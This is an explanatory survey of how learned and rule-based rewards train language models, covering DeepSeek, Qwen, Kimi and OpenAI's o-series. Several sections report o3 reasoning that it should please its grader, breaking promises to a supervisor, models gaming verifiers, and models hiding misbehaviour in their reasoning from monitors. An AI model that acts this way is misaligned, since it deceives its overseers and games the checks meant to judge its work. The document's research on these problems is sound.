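The goblins did little harm, and such a distinctive word is easy to count. If a reward slightly favoured confident phrasing or agreement with the user, that habit could spread in the same way and would be much harder to find. To make this kind of investigation more general, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

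### Models that act on beliefs about their grader

A policy can pick up a habit like the goblins without any representation of a grader, but a more capable model may learn that its work is scored and adjust its behaviour to what it believes will score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking.

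Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to mark every difficult test as "skip" is hacking its reward, but it may do so by habit, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model may still behave well as long as it predicts that good behaviour will earn reward.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves like one that tries to do what the developers want whenever the grader rewards what they want. Chains of thought sometimes reveal the difference. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader was rewarding even numbers. A version of o3 from late in training reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and a model that reads in its prompt what a grader rewards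 may suspect that it is being tested.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed before testing it, in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In these, the grader rewards one way of writing code, and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
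3. They gave both copies the same tasks and counted how often each wrote code in the first way.

If f is the first way of writing code, the measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when the grader wants the opposite)

If the first copy uses f in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. The two authorities must want different things. In trial runs with documents about only one authority, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour didn't show which authority they were following.

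The researchers tested the method on models whose priorities they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps for each copy favoured the authority it had been trained to please. They also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

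They then applied the method to intermediate versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew as reinforcement learning went on. Its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so it was not just becoming more obedient to everyone.

In one evaluation of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The figures show how often the model broke its promise.

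| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the rate at which the late version broke its promise before it had seen any of the documents, so the belief that finishing the task earns reward did not make an honest model dishonest. The belief that honesty earns reward did change the late version's behaviour, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The documents also discuss honesty at length, which may explain why both rates for the earlier version fell below where they had started.

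*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports a similar result from a second evaluation, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. These results all come from unfinished versions of o3 that OpenAI never released. The study doesn't show how much of the tendency safety training would remove.

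### A null result, and graders without a network

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, posted on the forum LessWrong on December 4, 2026, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

This was a course project, and one null result on a different model can't overturn the o3 findings, but it does count against the idea that any training on checkable tasks produces reward-seeking. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or may be too weak to form useful beliefs about its grader. Its training tasks may also have offered little to gain from predicting what the grader would reward. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* gives some support to this last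 possibility, reporting that Olmo-7b became misaligned in some training runs in which it learned to hack its rewards.

All of this can happen without a learned reward. The grader in Højmark and colleagues' documents scores code on verifiable tasks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) likewise shows models exploiting fixed checks after RLVR. The tasks asked for a general rule that explains a set of examples, but the checker tested only whether the answer classified those examples correctly. If 2, 4 and 8 belong to a group and 3 and 5 don't, "even numbers" passes, but so does "2, 4 or 8", which isn't a general rule. The trained models stopped producing general rules and listed the individual cases instead.

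The designer of a fixed check of this kind can find its gap and close it by adding hidden examples, whereas nobody can list a neural network's gaps in advance. That is a reason to prefer fixed checks where they exist, but a model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards can do so with either kind.

### How worrying this is

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning rewards from human comparisons, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The o3 results fit his concern about gaming. If a model is honest only because it believes that honesty earns reward, it may stop being honest when it believes nobody is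 grading.

A better grader might not solve this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one can look identical when graded. Punishing bad behaviour may therefore only teach the model more about what earns reward. Good results on safety tests are also less informative for the same reason.

*2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* disputes the inference that a model wants whatever its training rewards. In training, a reward is a number used to change the network's weights. A high reward strengthens whatever produced it, which may be a habit, a skill or a concern for the user, so the trained network need not pursue reward as a goal. One commenter on the essay doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could, and thinks that its drive to solve the task by any means appears only in certain coding contexts.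 The commenter still expects reinforcement learning to make sufficiently capable models at least partly reward-seeking, and considers that dangerous for similar reasons.

A model that really does seek reward might be less dangerous than it sounds if it seeks reward only for its current task, because it would have no obvious reason to make long-term plans against its developers. According to a researcher commenting on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a common first reaction to o3's reasoning late in its capabilities training was that o3 was this kind of model.

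Gray Swan's low measured rates of cheating for some current models show that developers can suppress cheating on tasks like those in the test. They are weaker evidence about motives, because a model that aims for a high score would also avoid cheating if it recognised the test. The o3 experiments are better evidence about motives because they show that a model's beliefs about its grader can determine whether it keeps a promise, and that this dependence grew during one training run. A takeover within three years would require many further steps, including long-term planning and the means to escape control, which these experiments did not examine.

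### Remedies

The usual remedy for over-optimisation is the KL penalty, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early is still useful if the developer knows roughly where the gold score peaks, and the rule from Aouad and colleagues suggests letting the budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

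A KL penalty also does little to prevent a small, targeted change in the policy. If a policy becomes ten times as likely to write a response that mentions a goblin, the penalty lowers that response's reward by only 0.09 at *DeepSeekMath*'s setting of β, and by 0.002 at R1-Zero's. If the grader adds more than that to the reward for mentioning goblins, the policy will still learn to mention them.

DeepSeek limited its use of learned rewards. For tasks without a reliable check, it relied mainly on supervised examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, far fewer than in R1-Zero's training with rule-based rewards. Over R1's final stage, which mixed reasoning tasks with general ones, its score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. Its AIME score rose from 78.1% to 79.8%, and its Codeforces rating from 1,746 to 2,029. A short phase can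 evidently make responses more appealing without the loss of ability that DeepSeek had seen. But a language model judged both chat tests, and DeepSeek did not run the same stage without the learned reward, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from that reward.

Another approach is to score each response with several reward models and use the lowest score. If three models give a response 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, which may still be higher than the score of an honest response, but the minimum is 0.1. To get a high score for a bad response, the policy then has to find errors that all three models share. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles and other pessimistic methods reduced over-optimisation. However, shared errors are common, especially among graders with the same training data. Several models fitted to the same playful examples might all have rewarded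 goblins. Repeated verdicts from a single model give even less protection because the model tends to repeat its mistakes, as Kong and colleagues' proof checks showed.

Retraining the grader on the policy's latest outputs addresses the cause that Gao and colleagues consider most important, because it brings those outputs back into the range the grader knows. If developers divide a run of total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of

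βd log k

In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, a policy that travels a distance of 8 against one reward model ends past the peak, with a gain of 1.35. If the reward model is retrained once, halfway, each half gives a gain of 1.78, for a total of 3.56. These calculated figures assume that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The calculation also leaves out ordinary noise in the grader, which retraining doesn't remove.

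There is some evidence that it helps to retrain the reward model as the policy improves. Wang and colleagues kept their process reward model fixed, and it lost its usefulness as the policy improved. Shao and colleagues kept retraining their proof verifier on new proofs and obtained a model whose work satisfied human experts. Retraining requires new labels and more computing.

Zhao and colleagues trained their verifier to reject empty responses only after a policy had exposed that flaw, but developers can also look for a grader's errors before a policy exploits them. A 2025 method called REFORM automates this search. It uses the reward model to guide a language model towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly, then adds those responses to the reward model's training data.

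The search for flaws in the grader has to be at least as thorough as the policy's own, because a large training run makes millions of attempts and each one also tests the grader.

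## How much published training relies on learned rewards

A flaw in a learned reward matters more if much of a model's training depends on that reward. This dependence can be measured as the share of training prompts that a neural network grades, the share of training steps that use learned rewards, the share of computing power spent on those steps, or how much of the finished model's ability came from learned rewards. These measures can differ widely for one model. DeepSeek has published enough about R1 to estimate the first three and to give a rough idea of the fourth.

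### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* describes four stages of training after the base model:

1. Supervised training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rule-based rewards.
3. Supervised training on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems.
4. Another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Rules graded the reasoning tasks, and two trained reward models graded general requests during the last 400 steps only.

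DeepSeek's researchers used the reward models only at the end because they found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. They did not use neural rewards for reasoning tasks, both because of the risk of reward hacking and to avoid having to retrain the reward models. They also left proofs out of the mathematics problems because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

One reward model scored helpfulness. To make its 66,000 training pairs, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 compare the two responses in each pair four times, in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear average preference. They also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses so that the model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. The other model scored safety and was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model read only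 the final answer, but the safety model also read the chain of thought, so its reward could change how the policy reasons as well as what it tells the user.

| Measure | Share that used learned rewards |
|---|---|
| Prompts prepared for reinforcement learning | 78,000 of 166,000, or 47% |
| Steps in the second round of reinforcement learning | 400 of 1,700, or 24% |
| Computing for the whole project | At most about 7% |

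Learned rewards played a smaller role than the prompt count suggests. The first round used 32 questions per step, and the second round kept most of the same settings. At that rate, 400 steps would cover at most 12,800 questions, less than a sixth of the general prompts.

The computing estimate starts from DeepSeek's total of 147,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour). R1-Zero took 101,000, which belong in the total because it generated the reasoning examples for R1's first stage. R1's own training took 41,000. If every step used the same amount of computing, the last 400 steps used at most 24% of R1's own training, or about 9,600 GPU-hours. This excludes training the reward models.

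Learned rewards probably contributed much more to R1's ability in conversation than any of these shares suggests. DeepSeek tested the model after each stage:

| After this stage | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First supervised training | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| 2. Rule-based rewards | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| 3. Second supervised training | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
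| 4. Rules, then rules and reward models | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 | 65.9 |

The fourth stage also included 1,300 steps with rule-based rewards alone, and DeepSeek doesn't report scores from just before it added the reward models. But the earlier round of rule-based training raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 5.7 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score, so rules are unlikely to explain most of the final gain on these two chat tests. Mathematics and programming scores were already close to their final values before any preference reward was used.

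### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4

Learned rewards play a larger role in DeepSeek's other models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules to score answers in a fixed format and tests to score solutions to programming problems. A trained reward model scored the rest, comparing free-form answers with a reference answer and judging creative writing without one. Its training data included the reasoning behind each score, which DeepSeek says reduced the risk of reward hacking on some tasks.

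DeepSeek-V3 also used written principles and voting to judge responses to open-ended questions. On RewardBench, which tests how well models judge responses, using six votes raised its accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%.

A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) combined reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in a single round of reinforcement learning, because training on them in separate stages can make a model lose earlier skills. Rules scored the reasoning and agent tasks, and a generative reward model scored the general requests using a separate rubric for each prompt. The round lasted thousands of steps, so learned rewards were no longer limited to a short final phase.

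DeepSeek also turned requests that look open-ended into tasks that code can check. In one example, a user wants a three-day trip with no repeated hotels or restaurants. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total. Many itineraries would meet these conditions, and finding one takes a long search, but code can check each one. A language-model agent wrote the tasks and the programs that check them, and made the tasks harder step by step. It produced 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

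DeepSeek's largest category of agent task was web search, with 50,275 of about 85,000 prompts. Some of these prompts had answers that another agent had verified. Others were ordinary requests for which searching was useful, and a generative reward model scored the responses to those using rubrics. The published count doesn't separate the two kinds, so readers can't calculate from it what share of the prompts relied on a learned reward.

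Learned rewards are also used in mathematics. For an experimental version called DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, DeepSeek added the proof data and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, which uses a learned grader. Less than a year earlier, DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because it lacked a reliable way to grade them.

For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. Each specialist learned from supervised examples and then through GRPO, with rewards suited to its field. Rules and tests scored the tasks that are easy to check. On other tasks, the model being trained judged its own answers against a rubric. DeepSeek no longer used scalar reward models, which need extensive human annotation.

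It then merged more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes a response. The specialist for that kind of task, called the teacher, reads it and gives its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The quantity to minimise is

L = Σ wᵢ D_KL(π_student ‖ πᵢ)

where πᵢ is teacher i, wᵢ is its weight and D_KL is the KL divergence. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.51. If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, it falls to 0.04.

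This stage replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-V3.2, and no rule, test or reward model scores the student's responses in it. Counting only the rewards given to the final model during the merger would therefore miss the rewards used to train every specialist it learned from.

### Other open recipes

Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 divide the scoring in a similar way. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes rule-based rewards for reasoning, followed by a general stage with over 20 kinds of task. Rules scored some of these tasks, such as following a required format. For others, the developers prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare the response with a reference answer. Where there was no reference answer, a scalar reward model trained on human preferences scored the response.

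*Read on Kimi-K2* describes how Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with pass-or-fail rewards on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and had the model judge its own answers on open-ended tasks.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Open-ended tasks | Kind of learned grader | Stated quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Rules for fixed-format answers | Tests | Preference scores and votes | Trained reward model, and the model itself | Not disclosed |
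| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Rules | Tests | Helpfulness and safety scores | Two trained scalar models | 88,000 reasoning and 78,000 general prompts |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Rules | Rules | Comparison with a reference, or a preference score | Prompted 72-billion-parameter model, and a trained scalar model | Over 20 kinds of general task |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | Comparisons guided by rubrics | The policy itself | Agent training data not released |
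| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Rules, plus a learned proof grader for Speciale | Rules | A rubric for each prompt | Generative reward model | About 85,000 agent prompts |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Rules | Tests | Rubrics | The policy itself, also trained to judge | More than ten teachers |

All six recipes score most mathematics and code with fixed checks, and open-ended work with a neural network. The kind of network varies more, with a shift from scalar reward models towards language models that apply rubrics. But four of the six models come from one company, so the table is weak evidence about the industry.

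The quantities are too different to compare, and outsiders often can't find the missing information. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two other leading models relied mainly on synthetic data for agent training. Their developers released neither that data nor a detailed account of how they made it.

### Rewards that are hard to count

When a model grades a response by comparing it with a reference answer, the reward is learned, but many researchers would call the task verifiable, so a count could put it in either category. Suppose rules grade 600 of 1,000 prompts, a model with reference answers grades 250, and a model without them grades 150. The learned share is 40% if both models count as learned and 15% if only the second does.

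This kind of grading is common. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba scored its image-and-text model's responses with rules where the answer was clear-cut, and used large Qwen models to compare other responses with a reference.

A reference answer makes grading easier, but a model that has one can still be exploited. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which graded some of Qwen3's tasks, accepted two thirds of the empty responses in Zhao and colleagues' tests, even though it had the reference answer. The error rates depended heavily on the prompt, so they don't show that Qwen3's training had this flaw. But they are a good reason to count such rewards as learned when considering how a policy could exploit them.

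Graders also influence training when they select data rather than supply a reward. For R1's second supervised stage, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. The earlier reinforcement learning had used only rules to check answers, but for some of this new data DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare the response with the known answer. Moonshot AI had a language model judge simulated agent tasks against rubrics to select training data. If a judge tends to approve a certain style, the next model can learn that style from the selected examples, even if its reinforcement learning uses only rules.

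### What a distilled model inherits

Through distillation, a model can pick up the effects of rewards that were used only to train another model. DeepSeek's V3 researchers tested this on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, by replacing its short reasoning examples with examples from specialist models trained with an early version of R1. The model's score rose from 74.6 to 83.2 on MATH-500 and from 31.1 to 37.4 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It also picked up R1's habit of writing long answers, and its answers to MATH-500 became about twice as long.

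V3's developers trained it partly on reasoning examples written by an internal version of R1. R1's developers then used V3 to rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning more readably, judge answers, and supply much of R1's other training data. Because V3 had been trained with learned rewards, those rewards could have influenced R1 well before its last 400 steps.

DeepSeek also trained six smaller models on R1's 800,000 supervised examples, without reinforcement learning. The reasoning examples came from R1 after its first round of rule-based training, before DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety to R1's training. The smaller models could therefore inherit the effects of the rule-based rewards, but not those of the two reward models.

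In DeepSeek-V4's method, a teacher can work much like a grader. Earlier versions of on-policy distillation gave each token the student wrote an advantage of

log(π_teacher / π_student)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5, the advantage is 0.59 when the teacher gives it 0.9 and −1.61 when the teacher gives it 0.1. A neural network therefore scores every token the student generates, even if the teacher was trained only on rewards from fixed rules. DeepSeek-V4 instead compares the two models' probabilities for all possible tokens, because scoring only the sampled token makes training noisy.

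Distillation also passes on any bad habit that a teacher acquired. If the reward used to train a writing specialist favoured a verbal tic, the student would learn it too, and an audit of the rewards in the last stage wouldn't find the cause. According to Lambert's December 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, distillation from several specialists began with MiMo-V2-Flash and has spread to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models, among others.

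### Training without the learned part

None of the large models in the table has a full comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without learned rewards. Smaller experiments suggest that the effect of learned rewards depends on the task. Yin and colleagues trained one model on mathematics with answer checks and another on chat with a reward model. The two scored nearly the same on MATH-500, but the model trained with answer checks scored less than half as high on AlpacaEval 2.

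Supervised examples did not fill this gap. When Yin and colleagues trained the same base model to imitate 5,000 chat responses from the UltraChat collection, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 4.3 to 2.6, its Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 12.6, and its MATH-500 score from 71.6 to 46.2. This is only one collection, and R1's supervised stages show that good examples can raise chat scores. But the result suggests that the reward model contributed more than exposure to chat requests.

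Zeng and colleagues trained three policies on code, and tests were a better reward than a learned model for two of them. Learned scores were more useful when added to fixed checks, as in Shum and colleagues' work on software repairs and HERO's results on mathematics problems with hard-to-check answers. Based on these results, a developer would lose little by dropping learned rewards for ordinary mathematics and code, but would lose more for complicated answers and probably the most for conversation.

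### The cost of grading

A scalar reward model takes fairly little compute to run, but a generative one generates text before it gives a score. Liu and colleagues found that R1 used far more tokens as a judge than their 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM, but was less accurate on everything except reasoning.

Developers can reduce the computing used for grading in several ways. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter grader trained on 160,000 judgments distilled from another model. Its developers also tested a 72-billion-parameter grader and chose to use one judgment per response, because repeated judgments did not improve grading enough to justify the extra computing. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes training without a separate grader and compares it with training that uses a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on data generated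 by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Few developers publish how much time or computation grading takes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that its hybrid checker made training take 25.7% longer, and Gunjal and colleagues report that their rubrics required about 120 judgments per question.

Rule-based rewards can also be slow to compute. During R1's training, running code and matching answers took so long that DeepSeek's researchers scheduled it alongside other work to avoid holding up training. They also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests were slow. For DeepSeek-V4, the company built a system that can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once.

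In distillation, storing a teacher model's full probabilities for a 10,000-token response would take more than a billion numbers if the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4's training system instead stores a more compact internal state for each token and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

### The scale of reinforcement learning in 2026

These costs matter more now that reinforcement learning, once a small addition to pretraining, uses more computing than pretraining does. Lambert compares the computing used for each in three models.

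| Model | Pretraining (million GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (million GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | About 0.05 |
| Reflection AI's Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 | About 7.1 | Over 1.7 |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 | About 0.44 | About 4 |

The pretraining figure for Inkling 2 Small is an estimate because Thinking Machines did not report how many processors it used. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because the processors spend much of their time generating rollouts, which uses them less efficiently.

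Beam's training included over 100 million rollouts, about 19 times as many as R1-Zero's. If a judge marked each one on 7.5 criteria, the average in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, it would make over 750 million judgments. At this scale, a small difference in the cost per judgment affects which rewards a developer can afford.

Lambert also shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI, combined, divide their computing. Pretraining falls from 67% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rise from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections, and the estimates do not separate learned rewards from rule-based ones.

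## What is known about rewards in OpenAI's o-series

OpenAI has confirmed two learned graders for the o-series, a reward model that judged safety and a language model that graded a web research agent built on o3. It has not described the reward that trained o1 and o3 in mathematics and programming, so any account of that reward is inference or guesswork. SemiAnalysis has estimated how much computing OpenAI and Anthropic use for reinforcement learning, but its estimates do not cover what scores the rollouts.

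### What OpenAI has stated

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, attributes the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning. It reports that o1 learned to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck, and that its accuracy on the AIME rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for training. In the announcement, OpenAI does not explain what the reward measured or what kind of grader produced it.

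OpenAI (2024) published a system card, a report on a model's training and safety tests, for the full version of o1. Its training section lists broad sources of data, such as scientific literature and paywalled archives, but again does not describe the reward. The card's sentence about models learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes reappears almost unchanged in OpenAI's cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* attributes those models' reasoning to reinforcement learning in the same general terms.

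In a passage on deception in the o1 card, OpenAI warns that models might become too agreeable by hacking their reward during the "RLHF alignment step". RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, so part of o1's training probably used a reward model fitted to people's choices. But the warning is about a general risk, and OpenAI gives no details of the step.

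### The safety reward

OpenAI has said more about how it trained the o-series on safety. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of its safety policies:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. The model answers requests with the relevant policies in its prompt, so its chain of thought refers to them. OpenAI then removes the policies from the prompts.
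3. A reward model with access to the policies filters these examples, and OpenAI fine-tunes the model on the ones that remain.
4. OpenAI trains the model further with reinforcement learning, and the same reward model supplies part of the reward.

In a published example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them. o1 decodes the request, reasons that the policy forbids helping people evade the law, and refuses. If every prompt carried a label such as "refuse" or "comply", a fixed rule could score many responses. A response that gives some harmless help and withholds the rest would be hard to score this way, but a network given the policy as input can score it.

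The fourth step uses a learned reward, though it is unclear whether OpenAI trained the network to grade or only prompted it. OpenAI calls it a "reward model" in its summary and a "judge LLM" that receives the safety specifications in the introduction to the full paper, reproduced in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3*. The second description suggests that the specifications are in the model's prompt. OpenAI also describes the signal as "additional", so the models probably had at least one other reward at this stage.

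OpenAI says it used deliberative alignment for its o-series models and reports safety results for o1. OpenAI (2025) also names the method in the o3-mini system card. The summary doesn't specify whether every model in the series went through both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning.

Secondary accounts disagree about whether the grader was given the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. According to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, the grader received the reasoning when it filtered examples but only the prompt and final answer when it assigned rewards. *LLMs之o3* describes the grader as scoring the reasoning too. BlueDot's version is more credible because it fits OpenAI's o1 announcement. The company wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, and said it therefore could not train "policy compliance or user preferences" onto it. A model that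 loses reward for signs of misbehavior in its reasoning may learn to hide them and still misbehave.

Even if BlueDot is right, safety training shaped o1's reasoning. The fine-tuning taught the model to imitate chains of thought that cite OpenAI's policies, and a learned grader selected those examples. This is hard to reconcile with the announcement unless OpenAI meant only that it would not use reinforcement learning to make the chain of thought comply with its policies.

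### A language model that grades research tasks

The clearest description of a grader for any o-series model is in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). Deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, runs on an early version of o3 that OpenAI adapted for browsing. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, some with known answers and others with rubrics. A "chain-of-thought model" graded the responses to both kinds.

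OpenAI therefore used a neural network even where it had a reference answer. One of the card's sample questions asks what percentage of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics went to Sweden. A language model can recognise the correct figure even if a research agent puts it in the middle of a paragraph or rounds it differently from the answer key. But language-model graders can also make mistakes that fixed code would not, such as accepting the empty responses in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

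By February 2025, OpenAI was using learned rewards outside safety for at least one variant of o3. OpenAI created the browsing tasks specifically for research, so the card doesn't show that it used learned rewards for the general version of o3. The card also omits whether OpenAI trained the grader for this purpose and how often the grader was wrong.

### What the coding results imply

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1 and o3 with o1-ioi, a system built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Researchers made o1-ioi by continuing o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems, then adding a separate procedure for choosing which programs to submit.

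For each part of a contest problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. The procedure ran them on 256 inputs that the model had generated and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups by three things: errors on the generated inputs, failures on the contest's public tests, and the verdict of a "learned scoring function". The researchers measured the effect of each stage on Codeforces contests:

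| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, after more reinforcement learning on code | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that failed public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2,214 |
| Early version of o3, without this procedure | 2,724 |

The learned scoring function only helped to choose among finished programs and was not a training reward. Its contribution on Codeforces was limited. Discarding programs that failed public tests added 285 rating points, while the rest of the procedure, including the learned scorer, added 122. At the IOI, the full procedure earned 213 points, compared with an expected 156 for random submissions.

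OpenAI did not use the learned scorer when it later tested o3 on the same IOI problems. For each problem, it submitted the 50 programs, out of 1,024, on which o3 had spent the most compute. These earned 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 therefore didn't need a learned scorer to choose its submissions, but OpenAI could still have used a reward model to train it.

OpenAI used a learned scoring function for mathematics too. o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each, and 93% when the scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. By September 2024, OpenAI had a network that could often pick out the right answer to a hard problem without an answer key. OpenAI could have used that network as a reward, but had little reason to on problems with known answers. The network may have been a by-product of training with answer checks, since a long training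 run produces a huge number of attempts already marked right or wrong.

Some indirect evidence suggests that tests supplied the reward for code. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes contest problems as "objectively gradable", and OpenAI ran the full test suite for every Codeforces problem in its evaluation. It also chose contests held after the cut-off date for the data used in reinforcement learning. This precaution makes most sense if that data could include contest problems. If OpenAI did train on such problems and could run their tests, it probably used the results in the reward. But it could have added a learned score, as Shum and colleagues later did for software repairs.

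o1 and o3 also run code while they work on a problem. For example, o3 often writes a slow but simple program and compares its output with that of a faster one. These checks are part of the rollout and don't determine its reward. OpenAI says that o3's more elaborate strategies emerged from "end-to-end" reinforcement learning. A reward for passing hidden tests would encourage the habit, because a program that o3 has checked is more likely to pass. So would a learned grader that was good at spotting bugs.

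The differences in o1's gains across subjects are also weak evidence about how it was rewarded. On the science test GPQA Diamond, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 percentage points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. Training mainly on problems with calculated answers could produce these differences. But writing out the working probably helps more in physics whatever the reward, and the published biology percentages are consistent with a set of only 19 questions.

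The study of reward-seeking in o3 doesn't show how OpenAI graded the model, because the "RLVR graders" in the documents that Højmark and colleagues used were fictional. The versions of o3 they tested came from a run without safety training, so the abilities o3 gained in that run can't have come from the safety grader.

### Guesses about step rewards

Lambert has argued for two different accounts of o1 in his newsletter, Interconnects. Soon after the model's release, he proposed in *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* that a process reward model had scored each step of o1's reasoning during training. In this account, training also rewarded the right answer and probably penalized length. Lambert also suspected that, when answering a user, o1 wrote several candidates for each step and kept the one it rated highest.

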